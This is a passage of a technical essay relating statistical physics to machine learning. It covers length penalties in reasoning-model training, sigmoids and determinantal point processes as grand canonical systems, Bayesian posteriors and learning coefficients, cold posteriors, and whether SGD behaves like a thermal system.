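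In their experiments, the discount cut the mean response of Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics problems from 218 tokens to 170, with accuracy unchanged at 91.1%. On olympiad problems, it shortened the responses of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from 1,060 tokens to 708, while accuracy fell from 36.9% to 35.7%. On a small competition test, Phi-4's accuracy rose from 51% to 61%. Accuracy held up partly because they reported, for each model, the setting that gave the shortest responses without lowering training accuracy. When they discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers.

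Ayoub and colleagues penalise movement away from a reference model, as in ordinary post-training, to stop the model from learning to quit early. But they periodically replace the reference with the current model, so the penalty slows the change at each stage without limiting the total. If each stage reached its optimum, k stages would multiply the original probabilities by exp(k·reward/β), which is the same as lowering the temperature from β to β/k. For the model that continues with probability 0.99, a fugacity of 0.99 per stage would reduce the mean length from 99 to 49, 33 and 24 after one, two and three stages, and to 9.5 after nine.

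Other methods vary the penalty per token. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a penalty that is larger for prompts the model usually gets right and smaller for hard ones. The two-question example suggests that a fixed budget doesn't require this, because a single penalty per token already gives the hard question more tokens. Different penalties could still make sense if hard problems are worth more, or if a uniform penalty outweighs the rare rewards on them.

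*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with an adjustable effort setting. Training penalizes each token, and the penalty per token falls exponentially as the setting rises. In a simplified analysis, the preferred length then grows linearly with the setting. For example, if the gap between accuracy and its ceiling shrinks as exp(−length/s), the value of one more token falls exponentially with length, so dividing the penalty per token by a constant factor adds a constant number of tokens. The actual total penalty is capped, and the analogy with a chemical potential fails beyond the cap because extra tokens add no further penalty.

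### Filled and empty sites

In some machine-learning models the grand canonical mathematics fits exactly. The oldest is the sigmoid unit, which is on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−h)). Consider a site that can hold one particle or none, with energy E when filled. Its two weights are 1 and exp((μ − E)/T), so the site is filled with probability

1/(1 + exp((E − μ)/T)).

This is the Fermi–Dirac distribution, which describes electrons, and it equals the sigmoid with h = (μ − E)/T. It applies to electrons because no two can occupy the same state, and to sigmoid units because they are designed to have two states.

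A program that tags photographs with any number of labels typically uses one sigmoid per label, which makes it a grand canonical system with one site per label. Requiring exactly one label turns it into a softmax, which corresponds to one particle among K states. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the sigmoids are 0.881, 0.731 and 0.5, so the mean number of labels is 2.11. Exactly one label appears 17.8% of the time, and in those cases the three labels have the softmax probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

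Adding a constant to every logit raises or lowers every sigmoid but leaves a softmax unchanged, because the softmax fixes the number of particles. The constant is the logarithm of a fugacity. Subtracting 1.80 from the logits brings the mean number of labels down to one and gives sigmoids of 0.549, 0.309 and 0.141. These still differ noticeably from the softmax probabilities, because fixing the average number of labels in so small a system is not equivalent to fixing the number itself.

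Determinantal point processes extend this to items that repel each other. They came from the quantum physics of fermions like electrons, and machine learning uses them to pick varied subsets, such as search results that don't repeat one another. A matrix L holds the similarity of each pair of items, and the probability of a subset is proportional to its weight, the determinant of the rows and columns of L for its items. If three items each have similarity 1 to themselves, the first two have similarity 0.9 to each other, and the third has similarity 0 to both, then the similar pair has weight 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and each of the other pairs has weight 1.

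Multiplying L by a number c multiplies the weight of every subset by c^(size), so c is a fugacity. In the example, the mean size is 1.25 at c = 1 and 1.97 at c = 4. If the size is fixed at two, c cancels, and the program always has an 8.7% chance of choosing the similar pair. In *Asymptotic Equivalence of Fixed-size and Varying-size Determinantal Point Processes*, Barthelmé, Amblard and Tremblay (2018) prove that as the collection grows, the two versions come to give the same probability that any given item or small group of items is in the subset, provided c makes the mean size equal to the fixed size. They also make explicit the connection with statistical physics, where such results are called equivalence of ensembles. If L is zero off the diagonal, the items are independent sigmoids, and fixing the size at one gives a softmax.

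The equivalence is useful because the version with varying size is much easier to compute. Its normaliser is the determinant of I + L, where I is the identity matrix, while the fixed-size version needs a sum over all products of k eigenvalues of L. Merhav gives the same reason for using the grand canonical ensemble with quantum particles. Fixing the number of particles ties the energy levels together, and without that constraint the sum becomes a product with one simple factor per level. Barthelmé and colleagues use the varying-size version to approximate the fixed-size one, and report that their formulas are extremely accurate and less prone to numerical problems than the exact method.

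## Training and Bayesian learning as thermal systems

A network's weights can have a Boltzmann distribution, just as its outputs can. The energy is the loss, which is the network's average error on the training data. Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability for every possible setting of the weights, fits this description exactly. Whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network, fits it depends on assumptions about noise that real networks violate.

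### The posterior and the amount of data

Bayesian learning starts from a prior φ(w), a distribution over the weights w that represents what one believes before seeing data. Let L_n(w) be the average log-loss of the network on n training examples. The network then gives the whole data set the probability exp(−nL_n(w)), and Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

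p(w | data) = φ(w) · exp(−nL_n(w)) / Z, with Z = ∫ φ(w) · exp(−nL_n(w)) dw.

The Bayesian posterior is a Boltzmann distribution with the prior as reference, the average loss per example as energy and T = 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The partition function Z is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. The model and the data determine the energies independently of the posterior probabilities, as the reward does in post-training.

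Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and the prior treats the three as equally likely. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the posterior probabilities are 0.065, 0.348 and 0.587. After 12 heads in 16 tosses, they are 0.0001, 0.110 and 0.890. Each hypothesis's average loss per toss is the same in both cases, so quadrupling the data has the same effect on the posterior as dividing the temperature T by four.

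Z is useful for comparing models. After 4 tosses, Z is 0.0599, slightly below the probability of 0.0625 that a fair-coin model gives the data. After 16 tosses, Z is about three times the fair-coin value.

### Half the effective number of parameters

The free energy of the posterior, in units of T, is −log Z. Sumio Watanabe worked out how it grows with the amount of data. Near a minimum w* of the loss, in the form given by Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, it is

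−log Z = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded.

The number λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that is often 1. Both come from the geometry of the loss. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, V(ε) grows like ε^λ, with an extra logarithmic factor if m is above 1. At T = 1/n, only weights with excess loss up to about 1/n keep much of their probability, so Z is roughly exp(−nL_n(w*)) · n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this gives the first two terms.

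Statisticians call a model regular if the loss around its minimum rises quadratically in every direction. With d parameters, the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum then fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. The penalty (d/2) log n is the one in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models.

Physics has a parallel in the equipartition theorem, which says that each quadratic term in a system's energy holds T/2 of energy on average. Differentiating −log Z with respect to n gives

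⟨L_n⟩ − L_n(w*) ≈ λ/n = λT.

A regular model therefore has an average energy of T/2 per parameter, as equipartition requires. Any other model behaves as if it had 2λ parameters, and its heat capacity is λ.

The difference can be large. Consider a network with a single input that multiplies it by w₁ and then by w₂, and suppose the correct output is always zero. Its squared error is proportional to w₁²w₂². This is zero whenever either weight is zero, however large the other one is. If the prior is uniform between −1 and 1 for each weight, the share of the square with w₁²w₂² below ε is

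V(ε) = √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For the regular loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with a share of πε/4, and λ = 1.

| ε | Share for w₁²w₂² | Share for w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−2) | 0.33 | 0.0079 |
| 10^(−4) | 0.056 | 0.000079 |
| 10^(−6) | 0.0079 | 0.00000079 |

At T = 10^(−6), the mean excess loss divided by T is 1.00 for the regular loss and 0.44 for the other. The second ratio approaches 1/2 slowly because of the logarithm.

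The expansion implies that the posterior can concentrate on weights that fit the data worse. For example, one region of weights might have a loss of 0.100 and λ = 50, and another a loss of 0.099 and λ = 100. The first has the lower free energy as long as 0.001n is less than 50 log n, which holds up to about 670,000 examples. Beyond that, the posterior moves to the second region. Cooling can similarly move a physical system from many high-energy states to a few low-energy ones.

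### Measuring the coefficient in a trained network

Nobody can compute V(ε) for a large network, but equipartition suggests a way to measure λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau et al., 2023) restricts the definition to the neighbourhood of one setting of the weights, so it applies to a trained network. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that widening the neighbourhood can never raise the coefficient, because a region's coefficient is the lowest of any point in it.

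The estimate samples weights w near the trained weights w* with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²),

where γ keeps the samples close to w* and 1/(nβ) is the temperature. The estimated coefficient is the mean rise in loss divided by that temperature:

λ̂ = nβ · (⟨L_n(w)⟩ − L_n(w*)).

The original choice was β = 1/log n, which makes the total excess loss n(⟨L_n⟩ − L_n(w*)) about λ log n, the second term of Watanabe's formula. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an average rise of 0.001 in the loss gives a coefficient of about 72. The program draws the samples by Langevin dynamics on small random batches of data.

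The theory assumes w* is an exact minimum of the loss over the whole data distribution, but a trained network is almost never at one. Chen and Murfet offer an explanation of why the estimates of λ are still stable. They break a distribution over token sequences into patterns of decreasing size and prove, under assumptions about the network's gradients, that the estimate hardly responds to the smallest patterns. They describe the inverse temperature as a "resolution dial". The loss w₁² + 10^(−8)·w₂² on the square illustrates this. It is regular with λ = 1, but at nβ = 72,000 the second term is too weak to confine w₂, so the estimate is about 0.5. It would approach 1 only at an nβ well above 10^8.

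*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the coefficient, unlike the curvature of the loss, does not change under a smooth change of coordinates. The paper applies the coefficient to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Researchers have also estimated the coefficient while varying only part of a network. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), they have used these refined coefficients to track how the attention heads of language models specialise during training. But the theorems describe a Bayesian posterior, and these networks were trained with SGD or a variant of it. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls Bayesian learning the best understood method for such models.

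### Susceptibilities

In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a system responds to a small outside influence, such as a magnet to a magnetic field. Baker and colleagues, in *Structural Inference* (2025), define one for small language models, with a change in the training data as the influence. Suppose a fraction h of the data comes from a new source, such as legal texts. The mean of any quantity A(w) under the posterior then changes at the rate

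d⟨A⟩/dh = −nβ · Cov(A, ΔL),

where ΔL(w) is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. The calculation is the one that gives the heat capacity, with the mixture of data varying instead of the temperature. The right-hand side involves only the original posterior, so one can predict the response without training on the new mixture.

For example, suppose a model has one weight w, whose best value is 0 on the original data and 1 on the new data, and the loss is half the squared error. With a flat prior, the posterior for a mixture with a fraction h of new data is a Gaussian centred at h, so the mean weight rises at rate 1 as h increases. The original posterior alone gives the same rate. Its variance is 1/(nβ), and the new loss minus the original loss is ΔL = ½ − w, so the rate is −nβ Cov(w, ΔL) = nβ Var(w) = 1.

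In Baker and colleagues' work, the quantity A measures the change in loss when only one part of the network varies, such as one attention head. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) calculates a separate susceptibility for each token in its context. The susceptibility to any shift in the data is a weighted average of these, and tokens with similar values form clusters. *Patterning* (2026) reverses the relation to look for the change in data that should produce a desired change in the network's structure. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses this method to reduce biases in reward models by altering the human preference data they learn from.

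The covariance formula is exact for the posterior, but only for small shifts. It describes how a distribution of weights around one trained network would move, but a network that SGD trains from scratch on the altered data could reach different weights.

### Cold posteriors

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, weighted by their posterior probability. If the model and the prior are right, no other method predicts better on average. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* by varying the posterior's temperature T. They sampled weights with probability density proportional to exp(−U/T), where U = nL_n − log φ combines the loss L_n and the prior φ, and T = 1 gives the Bayes posterior.

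For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the posterior average at T = 1 predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. Below about T = 0.1 the average was much better, and even at T = 0.0001 it beat the single network. For a film-review classifier, the average did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. A posterior at T = 0.1 is what Bayes' rule would give if every training example occurred ten times and the prior were also raised to the tenth power. Wenzel and colleagues listed earlier papers that had used cold posteriors (T < 1), two of them by accident.

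They first suspected their simulation, which treated the weights like molecules with positions and momenta. In equilibrium at temperature T, equipartition gives each momentum a mean kinetic energy of T/2, and the product of each weight and the slope of U with respect to that weight averages T. The simulation passed checks based on both facts. T = 1 also performed best on artificial data drawn from the prior, as it should. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect. The prior looked more suspicious, because networks drawn from it tended to assign nearly every image to the same few classes, but changing its width did not help.

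Several other explanations concern how people collect and process images. If three people had to agree on a label before an image entered the data set, the probability of the agreed label is p³, where p is the probability that one person chooses it. The image should then count as three examples, which corresponds to T = 1/3 for the loss. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that such curation can explain only part of the effect. Data augmentation, which adds flipped or shifted copies of each image, could also cause the posterior to give the evidence too little weight.

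Izmailov and colleagues, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), sampled posteriors with a more accurate method and found that networks predicted nearly as well at T = 1 as at the best temperature. They concluded that the cold posterior effect, in which networks predict better at T < 1, was largely an artefact of data augmentation. Noci and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), found that curation, augmentation or a poor prior could each produce the effect on its own. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adds that priors with heavier tails weaken the effect and that a better model of label noise partly removes it.

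*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a wrong model or prior produces the cold posterior effect only when the Bayesian posterior underfits the data. It also shows that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a different model with a different prior. Suppose a network gives the two possible labels of a photograph probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Cooling the loss to T = 0.5 squares these probabilities, and the squares add up to 0.82. Dividing by 0.82 gives the new model's probabilities, 0.988 and 0.012, and the factor of 0.82 becomes part of the new prior. A network that is undecided about the photograph gets a factor of 0.5. The new prior therefore favours networks that are confident about the training images, which is reasonable if people picked images that are easy to label.

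The latest test suggests that the approximations used to make Bayesian neural networks practical contribute to the cold posterior effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximate methods on three image collections, with four priors, temperatures from 1 down to 10^(−7) and no data augmentation. The size of the effect depended little on the prior and much more on the method. It was strong for mean-field methods, which treat the weights as independent Gaussians, and weak for methods that train several networks and push them apart. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that mean-field methods can make predictions too uncertain, which cooling partly corrects. Cheng and colleagues advise tuning T on held-out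 data before trying other simple priors.

So the effect seems to have no single cause. T = 1 is a prediction of Bayesian theory, whereas in a classifier the programmer can choose T freely. When a lower T does better, something in the model, the prior or the approximation is wrong, but we can't tell which from the best value of T.

### Gradient noise as heat

SGD keeps a single set of weights, not a distribution over them. At each step it estimates the gradient of the loss from a random batch of B examples and subtracts η times this estimate from the weights, where η is the learning rate. The random choice of examples makes the weights jitter, much as water molecules make a pollen grain jitter.

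Langevin dynamics is the ideal version of this motion. In a short time dt, a weight w moves by −L′(w)·dt plus Gaussian noise of variance 2T·dt. If many copies of the weight have the density ρ(w), the net flow of probability past a point is

J = −L′(w)ρ(w) − Tρ′(w).

The slope of the loss causes the first term, and the second arises because noise carries more copies out of crowded places than into them. Setting J to zero everywhere gives ρ′/ρ = −L′/T, and therefore

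ρ(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T).

The same argument works for many weights if the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point.

For SGD, let s² be the variance of one component of a single example's gradient. A batch of B examples reduces it to s²/B, so one step adds noise of variance η²s²/B. Treating the step as a time of η, Langevin dynamics would add 2Tη. The two match if

T = ηs²/(2B).

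Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei used a similar picture in 2017 to choose learning rates at which SGD approximately samples a Bayesian posterior. Around the same time, Samuel Smith and Quoc Le found that the best batch size grows in proportion to the learning rate. If only T matters, doubling both η and B should change little. Chaudhari and Soatto note in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference* (2017) that this fits experience with large batches.

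A bowl-shaped loss ½hw² allows an exact check. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh and adds noise, and the variance of w settles at

(T/h) / (1 − ηh/2),

whereas the Boltzmann formula gives T/h. At ηh = 0.1 the formula is 5% too low, at ηh = 1 it is too low by half, and at ηh = 2 the variance is infinite. Training often gets close to that limit. Farid found that when a small transformer trained by gradient descent, several of the largest curvatures settled 5% to 14% above 2/η. In those directions the motion isn't a slow drift with a little noise at all.

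### Where the heat picture breaks

Chaudhari and Soatto measured the gradient noise in small image networks and found that it is far from uniform across directions. The covariance matrix of the gradients had a rank of only 0.3% to 2% of its size, so the noise from batches moves the weights in a small fraction of directions.

When the noise in SGD differs between directions, each direction has its own temperature. If a model fits its data well, the variance of the per-example gradients in a direction is often close to the curvature h in that direction. The temperature is then ηh/(2B), and the variance of the weight is η/(2B) in both steep and flat directions. The Bayesian posterior has variance 1/(nh). For η = 0.1, B = 100 and n = 50,000, the two variances are equal only where h = 0.04. SGD spreads more widely than the posterior in steeper directions and less widely in flatter ones, so no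 single temperature T makes the two distributions match.

The noise temperature T(w) in SGD can also vary with the weights w. Where the loss is flat, the steady-state density is proportional to 1/T(w), so SGD spends twice as long where T is half as large.

With several weights, the steady state can also contain probability currents. Suppose the loss is ½(w₁² + 3w₂²) and the noise in the two weights has equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. If the noise were uncorrelated, the steady state would have no net motion. The correlated noise also makes the weights correlated in the steady state, and the steeper slope in w₂ makes them circulate clockwise around the minimum on average. The density stays constant, but detailed balance fails because more probability flows clockwise than counterclockwise.

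Chaudhari and Soatto prove, under a technical assumption about these currents, that the steady density is exp(−Φ/T)/Z with T = η/(2B). The potential Φ equals the loss only if the noise is uniform. SGD therefore minimises a free energy in which Φ is the energy. In one of their examples, the weights end up circling a saddle point of the loss, not a minimum. They also followed a small network for 100,000 passes through its data and found slow, regular components in the motion of its weights, which they interpret as loops. Weights that had not yet reached a steady state could also drift slowly, so this evidence is less conclusive than the proof.

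Training can take a very long time to reach a steady state. In a direction of curvature h, the influence of the initial weights fades after roughly 1/(ηh) steps. For a learning rate η = 0.1 and h = 10^(−5), that is a million steps, and large networks have many directions that are nearly flat. Some training never reaches a steady state. A classifier that gets every training example right can lower its log-loss by scaling up its logits, so its weights grow indefinitely unless large weights are penalized. Developers also usually lower the learning rate during training, which resembles annealing more than equilibrium at one temperature.

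### Relations that need only a steady state

Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, objects to the Langevin picture of SGD. For noise to survive as the step size shrinks, the noise per step must shrink like the square root of the step size, but in SGD it shrinks in proportion to the step size. SGD therefore becomes gradient descent without noise in the limit of very small steps.

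Yaida instead derives relations that assume only that the distribution of the weights has stopped changing. If g is the gradient from a batch, one step changes |w|² to

|w|² − 2η w·g + η²|g|².

In a steady state the average of |w|² stays the same, so

⟨w·∇L⟩ = ½η⟨|g|²⟩.

This holds for noise of any shape, with or without currents. For the bowl-shaped loss, it gives the exact variance, including the factor 1/(1 − ηh/2) that the Boltzmann formula omits. If the noise is uniform and the steps are small, it reduces to equipartition, with T for each weight.

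Both sides of the relation are easy to record during training. Yaida found that the running averages of the two sides converged in a network for handwritten digits and another for CIFAR-10, and took longer at lower learning rates. A program that cut the learning rate by 10% whenever the two sides agreed to within 1% reached about the same accuracy as a hand-made schedule. Agreement is necessary for a steady state but doesn't prove it. Yaida also points out that a network's steady state can depend on its training history, since at low learning rates the weights may stay near whichever minimum they reached first. The equilibrium state of a gas doesn't depend on its history in this way.

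A second relation links the average squared gradient of the full loss to the curvature. If the loss were quadratic with constant noise, this average would rise in proportion to the learning rate η when η is small. For the CIFAR-10 network it departed from a straight line even near η = 0.001, so the quadratic approximation is poor at most useful learning rates.

### Free energy and gas laws in 2025

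Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, measure the temperature instead of calculating it from η and B. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 at many learning rates, keeping the length of the weight vector fixed, and recorded the mean loss U and an estimate of the entropy S of the weights. The temperature is the slope dU/dS, as in physics. In a network too small to fit all its data, this temperature rose steadily with the learning rate. In a larger network, it fell towards zero at low learning rates because the noise depends on the weights. When the network fits every example perfectly, no example has a gradient, so the noise vanishes at the minimum and the weights settle there.

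Among the learning rates tested, the free energy U − TS was lowest at the one actually used. But that follows from the definition of T whenever U is a convex, rising function of S. The experiment shows that U depends on S in this way, but not that the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution with the loss as energy.

A second paper from the group adds pressure and volume. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, study networks whose normalisation layers make the output independent of the length of the weight vector. The gradient is then perpendicular to the weights, so every step lengthens the vector, while weight decay shortens it. If half the squared length plays the part of volume V and the weight decay that of pressure p, uniform noise gives

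pV = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2 for d weights.

This is the ideal gas law, although the weights interact strongly and the particles of an ideal gas don't interact at all.

The noise in real networks isn't uniform, so the energy is again an unknown potential, and they could run only two of their four tests on a real network. They trained an image network with 43,692 weights for a million steps at each of many settings. The length of the weight vector followed the theory except at large learning rates and weight decays. They also tested a Maxwell relation, one of the identities that link how a gas's entropy, pressure, volume and temperature change. With δ for the weight decay, it says

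∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log δ = (d − 1)/2,

and the smoothed measurements agreed to within about 3%.

That agreement is weaker evidence for thermodynamics than it looks. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by a number c divides the gradient by c. If the learning rate η is also multiplied by c² and the weight decay δ is divided by c², every training step is the same as before, apart from the scale. The entropy rises by (d − 1)·log c, log η rises by 2·log c and log δ falls by 2·log c, which gives the Maxwell relation exactly. Any steady state of such a network satisfies it, whether or not the weights are in thermal equilibrium, so the test mainly confirms that the entropy estimates are accurate.
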